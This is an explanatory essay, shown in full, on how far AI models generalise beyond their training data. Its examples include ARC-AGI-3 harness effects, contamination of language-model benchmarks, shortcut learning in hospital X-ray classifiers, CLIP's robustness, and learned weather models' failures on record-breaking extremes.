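Every language model that Gupta and colleagues tested did worse than the 6-gram rule when the prompt didn't describe the machine. This result doesn't fit the usual picture of a pattern recognizer, because the 6-gram rule is itself a very primitive one. The prompt usually contained enough similar stretches for copying to work, but the language models used them less well than the rule did.

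Once the researchers described the machine to GPT-5, it predicted the next output about as well as the exhaustive search. So it could do the necessary reasoning but hadn't worked out from the examples alone that it needed to. When completing strings, however, GPT-5 seems to have done worse with the technical description, and even with the story about rooms it still scored below the 6-gram rule. These estimates are rough because the researchers tested GPT-5 on only 30 machines.

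The problems are also not guaranteed to be new. Only 78,786 languages of this kind exist, and some, such as the one based on an even number of a's, are textbook examples. Drawing at random removes the bias towards famous examples but can still select them.

### What an ARC-AGI task demands

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to test solvers on new problems, so each task has a different rule to work out. In the first two benchmarks, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies this rule to a new grid. For example, the rule might be that every blue square falls to the bottom. Remembering the answer to another puzzle is of little use, though practice with common kinds of rule may help.

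In the turn-based games of ARC-AGI-3, the player has to try the controls, find out how objects affect one another, infer what counts as winning, and plan a series of moves, all with little feedback. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported when the benchmark launched that people had solved all 135 games without instructions, though this doesn't mean that every person solved every game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. The benchmark measures both whether a system finishes and how many actions it needs.

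When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported lower scores for two later models, 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the setup common to all developers.

ARC Prize also found that Astra kept notes in its own compact shorthand, recording where objects were, what rules it had inferred and which moves it planned to make. In a separate test that allowed it to write and run programs, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for combat and another for the patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Much of this may draw on techniques familiar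 from its training, but the rules it wrote down had to come from the game itself.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

The difference between Astra's scores of 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Both scores came on the same day, so the difference doesn't reflect progress over time. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and used OpenAI's method for compressing long conversations, called compaction.

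ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several reasoning effort settings. Even with effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter and 35.2 percent with the Standard harness. This suggests that Astra missed many points under the Standard harness because it lost track of what it had already worked out, not because it could not work it out. With the Provider Adapter at the highest effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

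The 62.7 percent score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models or with the scores from March. The 99.9 percent score measures how well Astra plays with the memory tools that its developer built for it. In October 2026, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported criticism that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization and on software that rival developers can't use. This is a good reason not to rank Astra against rivals by the higher score. It is a weaker objection to the claim that Astra can learn unfamiliar games, because the 62.7 percent score did not depend on that software and because, according to ARC Prize, the Provider Adapter helps the model remember a game but doesn't explain the rules.

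The harness also affects how we should read the older scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of retained reasoning and compaction on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With both settings enabled, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Some of the March failures may therefore have come from poor memory between turns as well as difficulty with new rules.

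### Unsolved problems in mathematics

An unsolved mathematics problem is new in a stronger sense than a game someone has just designed, because there is no solution to copy unless one has gone unnoticed in an old paper. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, built its FrontierMath Erdős set from 68 open problems and named it after Paul Erdős, a mathematician famous for posing such problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 within the test's fixed budget.

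The 66 failures are weak evidence for the limit claim, because human experts had also failed to solve these problems. The two successes matter more because they are evidence against the idea that a model can only repeat solutions it has seen. In a similar example, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about whether certain networks always have a set of loops that together cover every link exactly twice.

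Even so, a new proof can consist entirely of familiar steps, as many human proofs do. An unpublished proof contradicts the claim that models are limited to what resembles their training data if "resembles" refers to the whole solution. The claim might survive if the word refers to each step, but it would then allow for models finding things that nobody knew.

### Contamination and practice

The most common objection to good results is contamination, which means that test items or close copies were in the training data. Nezhurina and colleagues found a likely case. In May 2024 they published the puzzle about Alice's brother, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet the following month. The model nearly always solved the published puzzle and a version that replaced Alice with Bob, but it did badly on an unpublished version that mentioned both Alice and Bob.

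The researchers couldn't check Claude's training data, so they tested whether contamination could produce this result. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which had almost always failed the puzzle, on examples generated from the original wording. It then solved most versions of the original puzzle and the Bob puzzle, but still failed on the version with both names. This shows that a model can get a nearly perfect score on one puzzle without learning to solve a very similar one, but it doesn't prove that Claude had trained on the puzzle.

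Published tests lose value in the same way. *The Riddle Riddle* prints all 30 pairs with their answers, so a high score from a later model could come from training on them. ARC Prize limits the problem by keeping the games used for its official scores private. Scores on its public demonstration games are much weaker evidence, since developers can study those games in advance. By July 2026, a system called Tycho, which builds and tests a working model of each game, had reached 100 percent on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

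Although the test games were hidden, Astra may have practised on similar ones, and outsiders can't tell how much. Extensive practice would make its score less impressive by Chollet's standard. Llama's training helped it only with puzzles worded almost exactly like the examples. But if Astra practised on other games, it must have learned something that also works on games whose rules it had to discover. That would contradict the claim that a system succeeds only on games it has effectively seen, but it would not show that Astra can handle a kind of task it has never practised in any form.

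### Solving hard problems and misreading easy ones

The same model can do well on hard problems and badly on simple ones. R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B solved 73 percent of the AIME problems but almost none of the puzzles about friends, and OpenAI credits Sol with proving a famous conjecture although its scores on ARC-AGI-3 were low. These results don't fit a single scale of ability. A model has to recognize what kind of problem it faces before it can solve it, and the two kinds of test examine different parts of this process.

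Most of the wording of an altered riddle points to a familiar answer, and only a word or two points away from it. The model may be able to solve the new version but start solving the old one instead. This would explain why models that remembered a riddle better were more likely to get its altered version wrong. It also fits GPT-5's results on the random languages, where a description of the machine raised its accuracy at predicting outputs from 83.6 to 96.7 percent. An unsolved mathematical problem has no well-known answer to mislead the model. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete inside a network, which could explain why a small change in wording can change which mechanism determines the answer.

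The test conditions also differ. A model working on an open problem can spend a long time on it and try several approaches, while the models in *The Riddle Riddle* had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Players in ARC-AGI-3 also get feedback on wrong assumptions. If a player expects a control to move a block left and the block moves right, the next screen shows the mistake. A model answering an altered riddle gets no such feedback if it answers a different question.

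Developers may be able to train away at least part of this weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that a model can have learned the old riddles well and still detect when one has changed. The newest models in these altered-problem tests date from early 2026, so the tests don't show whether GPT-6 Astra would also solve a new game but answer "fire" to a riddle that describes a plant.

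## Image recognition in new places, hospitals and cameras

A hospital that installs an image classifier doesn't choose how its images differ from the training data, and its staff may not know which differences affect the classifier. Researchers therefore test classifiers on images from places that supplied no training data, and compare the results with the score on held-out images from the same sources as the training data.

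### A pneumonia detector that recognized the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) made the comparison between hospital A and hospital B using data from real hospitals. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both to detect pneumonia, and used the Indiana X-rays only for testing.

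They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random film with pneumonia than to a random film without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out films from the two hospitals together, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Its AUC was also much lower on each hospital's held-out films separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

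The combined score was so high because the network could raise it by identifying which hospital a film came from. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's films and 1.2 percent of NIH's. If we draw one film with pneumonia and one without from the two collections, about 73 percent of such pairs have the pneumonia film from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A program that always ranks Mount Sinai higher gets these pairs right without using any information from the lungs. In another 25 percent, both films come from the same hospital, and the program is right half the time. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program.

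A network can easily learn this shortcut. The researchers trained one to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9 percent of the films from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, like the stamp in the earlier examples. Cropping out the token wouldn't have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards every time. The researchers noticed only after looking through the images by hand that the two used machines from different manufacturers, and that one set of films was stored with inverted colours.

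To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the fault, the researchers built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Five percent of the patients in every group had pneumonia, but they varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on held-out films | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
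| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Networks that did better on the held-out films did worse in Indiana. The held-out films had the same link between hospital and disease as the training films, so networks could use the shortcut to do well on them too. Testing on more of these films would have made the scores more precise without showing how well the networks would do at a new hospital.

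This is a serious fault, but it doesn't fit the claim of a strict limit. The original network's score of 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its scores within either training hospital, so what it had learned about lungs seems to have transferred. It lost the extra points that came from recognizing the hospital. The Indiana score is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the 3,807 films there showed pneumonia. Zech and colleagues caution that Mount Sinai's labels counted a film as positive even when a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so some of the difference between hospitals comes from the labels. In two of their five comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals, performance didn't drop significantly.

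Some shortcuts work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and many of NIH's X-rays of collapsed lungs show the tube. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet. A test at a second hospital wouldn't reveal the problem if its X-rays also came mostly from treated patients.

Removing the known misleading clues doesn't guarantee that a network will use the right ones. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) studied networks that tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia. The researchers dealt with several faults of earlier work, including large age differences between the groups, traces of image processing and differences in lung position. The networks still used the source of the data to tell the diseases apart.

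### ImageNetV2 and WILDS

For ordinary photographs, the standard test during the 2010s was ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could to make a new test set, ImageNetV2. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set than on the original.

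Models that improved on the old test images improved slightly more on the new ones. This is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old images, since the newest models would then have gained less on the new images than on the old. Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the drop to how the photographs were selected. Recht's group had tried to match how easily people recognized the old images, but noise in that measurement made the new ones harder than intended. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A model can therefore score lower on new data just because the new test is harder.

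ImageNetV2 was designed to keep everything the same, whereas WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in real use, such as new hospitals, new wildlife cameras and satellite pictures from later years. One, Camelyon17, contains patches of lymph-node tissue, half of them with tumours. A standard network classified 93.2 percent of patches correctly at the hospitals it had trained on and 70.3 percent at another hospital, where guessing would have given 50 percent.

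### How to read an accuracy plot

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) examines whether a model's accuracy on familiar (in-distribution) data predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) data. It plots each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical axis. A model that is equally accurate on both lies on the diagonal, and a model's vertical distance below the diagonal is the number of percentage points it loses on unfamiliar data. Researchers usually stretch both axes near 0 and 100 percent, because going from 98 to 99 percent halves the errors, while going from 50 to 51 percent hardly changes them.

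For many shifts, the points lay close to a single line. This held for variants of ImageNet and of the smaller photo collection CIFAR-10, for satellite pictures and for wildlife photographs, across different network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. Existing theory does not predict this much regularity. The bound by Ben-David and colleagues, for example, allows two classifiers with the same source error to have very different target errors.

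The line lets engineers predict how a better model will do in a new place, but they first need labelled data from that place to find the line. Miller and colleagues also found a weaker correlation for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 images and for Camelyon17, where a model's score at the familiar hospitals was a poorer guide to its score at the new one. In Zech's five groups of patients the correlation was negative, although those networks differed in their training and held-out films, so the comparison with Miller's plots is not exact.

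Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used the line as a baseline for judging robustness. If a model has accuracy a on the old data and b on the new data, and β(a) is the accuracy on the new data that the line predicts for ordinary models with accuracy a, then

effective robustness = b − β(a)

Suppose ordinary models that score 75 percent on the old data score 60 percent on the new data. A model with those scores has lost 15 points, but its effective robustness is zero because that loss is normal. For another model that scores 70 percent on the old data, the line for ordinary models predicts 54 percent on the new data. If the model scores 62 percent instead, its effective robustness is 8 points. A positive value means that a model does better on the new data than its score on the old data would suggest, but the model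 may still be unreliable.

Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Most techniques meant to make models robust gave no effective robustness to natural shifts in the images, and training that helped with artificial noise often didn't help with these shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets.

### CLIP and the images removed from its training data

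CLIP appeared to break the pattern in 2021. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web to match each picture with its caption. To classify a photograph, the model compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a banana", so it doesn't need to train on ImageNet's own examples. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, by Radford, Kim and colleagues, compared CLIP with ResNet-101, a conventional network with the same accuracy on ImageNet.

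| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects in unusual positions and settings | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |

The two models tie on ImageNet, so if ResNet-101 lies close to the line, the difference between them in each of the other rows is roughly CLIP's effective robustness. That difference is about 6 points on ImageNetV2 and 51 on the renditions.

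These tests are out-of-distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet's photographs, but they may not be for CLIP, which trained on images from the web, where paintings, cartoons and sketches are common. CLIP might have learned something more general about objects, or it might have seen more of what was in the tests. Fang and colleagues (2022) varied the possible causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*. The variety of the training images explained most of the gain, while learning from captions itself contributed little or nothing.

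*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested the second explanation. The researchers deleted images from a web-scale training set so that its closest matches to the test images were no closer than ImageNet's, then trained new CLIP models on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and still did far better on the shifted tests than ImageNet models with the same scores on the ordinary test. The researchers concluded that high similarity to the test images can't be the whole explanation.

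Deleting the closest matches to a test sketch can still leave many other sketches in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore removed entire styles for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They built one training set of natural photographs and another of renditions, and trained CLIP models on each. A model trained only on photographs did much worse on renditions than a model whose training data included them. They concluded that a significant part of CLIP's apparent robustness came from training on the styles used in the tests.

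The two results are compatible. A CLIP model can recognize a test image without having trained on a near copy, which counts against the limit claim if "resemble" means a close visual match. But it does much better when its training data includes other pictures in the same style. A model that has seen drawings of dogs and photographs of a rarer animal may recognize a drawing of that animal by analogy, which is consistent with the limit claim.

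Models trained on web-scale data may already have seen the kinds of images that older tests treated as unfamiliar. A test of sketches measured extrapolation in 2019, but it may now measure how many sketches a developer collected. Familiarity with the subject matters as well as the style. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) counted how often concepts occurred in the training data of image-and-text models. They found that each tenfold increase in examples went with roughly the same gain in accuracy, so a concept that is rare on the web remains difficult even for a model trained on hundreds of millions of images.

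### Transfer in biology

Ecologists have this problem with camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. Each camera stands in one place, so its pictures share a background, an angle and a set of local species. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O’Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) describes a network trained on more than 3 million such images from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97 percent accurate on images from the sources it had trained on, but as low as about 36 percent on other datasets.

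Tabak and colleagues, who built the network, reported in 2020 that its scores on outside datasets ranged from 36 to 91 percent, with the best result on images from Canada. An ecologist couldn't tell from the 97 percent score which of these results to expect.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray's article in PLOS Biology is an opinion piece that reviews earlier work without new experiments. They argue that a benchmark can never include all the distances, angles, backgrounds and species that a camera will record, and that benchmark scores may be unrelated or even inversely related to accuracy in use. In one example, the models that scored best on standard measures for estimating the posture of birds in a flock weren't the most accurate when researchers checked the results by hand.

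Miller's results don't support such a general verdict, since ordinary scores predicted well how models would rank under many shifts, including one between wildlife cameras. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray also come close to the limit claim when they write that a model trained on a category such as "bottle" has "no ability" to identify cases outside the visual distributions it trained on. The removal experiments with CLIP are hard to reconcile with this, and a range of 36 to 91 percent shows that transfer occurs but is unreliable. There is much better support for their practical conclusion that the only true evaluation for a particular use is a test on data from that use.

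### Recognizing objects by their outline

A change of camera alters many features at once, whereas experiments on shape remove only chosen features and so can show which ones a network relies on. In 2018, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reported a test of 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object. The network's first choice matched the outline for only 5 of them. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) described similar pictures by Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge and colleagues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People nearly always answered "cat", while four networks tended to answer "elephant".

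A much larger comparison appeared in the journal iScience in September 2026. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mensch besser als KI*, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. Some pictures were black silhouettes, and some showed only a texture such as fur. Others filled the frame with small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed its overall outline.

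No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever the object could be identified only by its overall outline. In a follow-up, the researchers filled the outlines with small crosses. People still named the objects easily, but most networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window screen" or "chain mail". Networks trained on images with text were closer to people overall, but they lost this advantage when the outline was disrupted or shown alone. Swissinfo's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* reported He's conclusion that current vision models don't fully resemble human vision, even though they train on enormous numbers of photographs taken by people.

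Two related experiments suggest how large the gap between people and networks can be. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used images that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. Five leading networks named the shape in 35 percent of trials and the texture in 27 percent. People named the shape correctly in 87 percent and the texture in 56 percent. The researchers told people which feature to name but didn't tell the networks. That difference can't explain the whole gap, since the networks named either the shape or the texture in only about 61 percent of trials.

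In the other experiment, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues showed 50 people and 1,038 networks broken outlines of objects from 12 categories (*Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, 2026). An earlier paper on the same work, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), reported that people stayed highly accurate even when the outlines were badly fragmented, while most networks were near chance (about 8 percent with 12 categories). Only models trained on billions of images began to approach human accuracy.

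Researchers disagree about what this weakness is. BIFOLD's *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How AI “Sees” Images* describes work by Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), who object to testing networks with pictures that force a choice between shape and texture. They instead suppressed one feature at a time and found that conventional image networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the curve of an ear. This still fits the results with silhouettes and crosses, because a network that uses local shape may ignore how the parts fit together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether models use the arrangement of parts. Each pair of images contains the same pieces in different positions, showing different objects, and a model gets credit only if it recognizes both. Scores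 varied widely across the 86 models, and some recent transformers did best.

Networks can do better than people on some degraded pictures. Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) hid large parts of natural photographs and asked people and networks to categorize them quickly. Models trained on images and text did better than people on the most heavily covered pictures, while most models trained on images alone got much worse. The visible parts of a photograph keep their texture and detail, which a silhouette lacks. The time pressure may also have held people back.

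Silhouettes are a useful test of the claim that AI pattern recognition fails beyond the signals it was trained on, because a person can identify an object from its outline. The networks' failures support the weaker claim that they become less reliable as images become less familiar. These failures also matter in practice. According to the iScience study, a self-driving car in fog or at dusk may have little more than an outline to go on.

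### What the remedies achieve

The most dependable remedy is wider training data. In Zech's experiment, the networks trained on one hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana, and the network trained on both scored 0.815. With only 39 cases in Indiana, part of that gain could be chance. Pooling data can also create a shortcut if the hospitals have different rates of disease. When Zech and colleagues made the rates equal, the score in Indiana was 0.732, compared with 0.641 to 0.703 for the unequal groups. This precaution is easy if the developers know which groups to balance. The camera-trap network, with its 18 studies, shows that networks trained on wider data still need testing.

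Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, for example with changed colours, blurring or added noise. Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, combined two such methods and raised a standard network's accuracy on paintings, cartoons and other renditions from about 36 to 47 percent. The same kind of training didn't help with other shifts, such as changes in geography. Augmentation works best when the alterations resemble the differences between the training images and the new ones.

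Researchers disagree more about how to fix weaknesses with shape. In a position paper, *CNNs Don't See Shape* (2026), Kayyam, who works for the chip company BrainChip, argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks, the standard design of the 2010s, will stay biased towards texture however much data or augmentation they get. His claim doesn't cover every kind of model, and *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) found that networks trained on sequences of views of a scene, together with information about the camera's movement, matched 350 people in judging three-dimensional shape. The networks had not been trained on that task.

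Developers with labelled images from a new place can also fine-tune an existing model on them. In the CLIP paper, fitting a classifier to ImageNet's training images raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points, to 85.4 percent, but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. So a model can improve at one hospital without improving at the next. Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, reduced this loss of accuracy by averaging the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models. Their method scored 4 to 6 points higher on shifted tests than earlier methods.

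If the new images have no labels, developers can try domain adaptation, which trains a model to represent images from both places in similar ways. But this can make the model less accurate. *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets* describes a model whose accuracy fell by 10 percent after researchers adapted it from product photographs to everyday pictures, because the lighting, angles and backgrounds were too different.

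Local validation helps users decide whether to rely on a model, though it doesn't make the model more accurate. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend online tools that let researchers run a published model on their own labelled images before adopting it. The main difficulty is finding enough positive cases. If a hospital measures a detection rate of 90 percent on 39 cases, the number Indiana had, the margin of error is about plus or minus 9 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 380 cases, which means labelling about 38,000 films at Indiana's pneumonia rate of 1 percent.

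## Forecasting weather that has no precedent

Few AI systems in everyday use can be tested as directly as weather models for whether they work beyond the signals they were trained on. Forecasters can check each forecast against the weather that follows, so nobody has to label the test data. They have decades of global records, usually know which years a model trained on, and can compare it with strong physics-based models. Researchers can also remove chosen storms from the training data and see whether the model still forecasts storms like them.

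### How a learned weather model differs from a physics-based one

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how conditions in each box will change. The same equations apply when a temperature passes the historical record, although these models have other weaknesses, such as limited resolution and simplified clouds. The usual benchmarks come from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one high-resolution forecast (HRES) and an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions (IFS-ENS).

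A learned model has no such equations. It is a network M with parameters θ that takes the state of the atmosphere x at time t and outputs the state a few hours later:

x(t + Δt) = M(x(t); θ)

A learned weather model that predicts six hours ahead makes a five-day forecast in 20 steps, using each output as the next input. Most learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF makes by combining observations with a physics-based model. Their starting conditions usually come from a physics-based system too. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that AI therefore shifts the need for physics-based modelling but doesn't remove it.

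Learned models now match or beat numerical models on scores averaged over the whole globe and year. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) review 73 peer-reviewed studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* and report that GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, did better than HRES, a numerical model, on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. But a three-day heatwave in one region hardly affects such an average, so these scores are a poor guide to how a model handles one.

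### Training without strong tropical cyclones

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a learned model can forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data. The researchers used FourCastNet, an early model that required little enough computation to train many times, though each copy still took about a week on four graphics processors.

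The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa), and stronger cyclones have lower pressure. They made five training sets from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. For one set, noTC, they removed every global snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, along with the snapshots just before it. This removed a quarter of the data and nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three categories on the hurricane scale. For a control set, Rand, they removed a different quarter at random but kept the strong cyclones.

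The researchers trained five copies of FourCastNet on each set from different random starting parameters, for a total of 25 models. They tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, which they treated as Category 5 because the storms' pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. For each storm, they ran every model from 51 slightly different starting states.

| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
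|---|---|---|
| Full | nothing | fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Rand | a random quarter, but no strong tropical cyclones | about as good as Full |
| noTC | strong cyclones throughout the tropics | storms weakened or stalled near 980 hPa |
| noWP | strong cyclones in the western Pacific only | Pacific storms intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |
| noNA | strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Atlantic storms intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

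Hurricane Lee shows how serious the noTC error could be. In 2023 its winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all forecasts from the Full and Rand models predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every noTC forecast predicted that the storm would weaken at first and then strengthen slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. Forecasters relying on the noTC models would have prepared for a Category 3 storm and would have had no sign that the forecasts were wrong.

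The noTC models did the same with the other storms. If a forecast began after a cyclone's pressure had already fallen below 988 hPa, they predicted that the cyclone would weaken towards the pressures in their training data. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation was becoming unstable. The noTC models still forecast cyclone paths and ordinary global weather about as well as the Full models, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

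The noTC training set contained many pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. Those storms get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. The winds that accompany low pressure also differ between the two kinds of storm. So a training example can match a new storm on central pressure, the most obvious measure, without helping to forecast it.

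Training on strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help. The noWP models forecast that every test storm in the western Pacific would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 they did about as well as the Full models. This transfer by analogy somewhat surprised Sun and colleagues because the model's inputs implicitly contain the location.

The researchers also checked whether the forecast storms obeyed a basic physical balance. Above the surface layer, the pressure force pulling air towards the centre of a cyclone should roughly equal the outward forces on the rotating air:

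g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g the acceleration of gravity, and f a term for the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 kept this balance, but neither the Full nor the noTC forecasts did within about 200 km of the centre. The Full models could therefore forecast strong cyclones fairly well without reproducing a relationship that holds in all such cyclones. The noTC models reproduced the balance no worse than the Full models, so the imbalance doesn't explain why the noTC models failed.

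The experiment covers one model and one kind of weather, and removing storms from the training data left a wide gap between the strongest training example and the test. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same weakness because those models learn in the same general way, but they call this speculation. An earlier study, *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024), supports this expectation. It used a physics-based model to simulate how a 2017 storm over California would differ in a changed climate. AFNO, the network design behind FourCastNet, lost almost all of that difference within 24 hours. But Sun and colleagues also cite work by Rackow and others in which learned models kept relatively good short-term skill under climate change.

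### The Dubai rainfall of 2024

In 2024 Dubai had about twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data. GraphCast and ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead, according to a later study by Sun's group that Messori and colleagues describe. Sun's group attributes this success to similar events in other parts of the world, which would make it another case of transfer by analogy.

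If so, the rain was unprecedented in Dubai, but the training data included similar rain elsewhere, so the forecast is not evidence against the claimed limit. Sun and colleagues recommend checking for dynamically similar events anywhere in the training data before calling an event out-of-distribution.

### The heat, cold and wind records of 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested finished models on a very large number of local records. They divided the land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell s and calendar month m, the heat record was the highest temperature in the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017:

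r(s, m) = max x(s, t), over all times t in month m

They then checked the data at two times a day in 2020 and counted every case in which a cell's temperature exceeded its record for that month. They found 162,751 heat records and, using similar definitions, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single event can produce many of these records. For example, a heatwave that covers 100 cells for two days can produce 400.

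Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with GraphCast and two other learned models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over all of 2020, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES, except that Pangu-Weather did worse on temperature. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at nearly every lead time, with its biggest advantage in the first few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

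The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, while HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit cap near the most extreme training value. If there is a cap, it must depend on the location and season rather than being a single limit on a model's output, because a record for January is often an ordinary temperature for July in the same place.

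### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on days when an extreme occurred rewards exaggeration, because false alarms fall on days that aren't scored. This problem is called the forecaster's dilemma. For example, a forecaster who predicts a record every day would look perfect, and could look better than one who predicts a record only when the evidence supports it.

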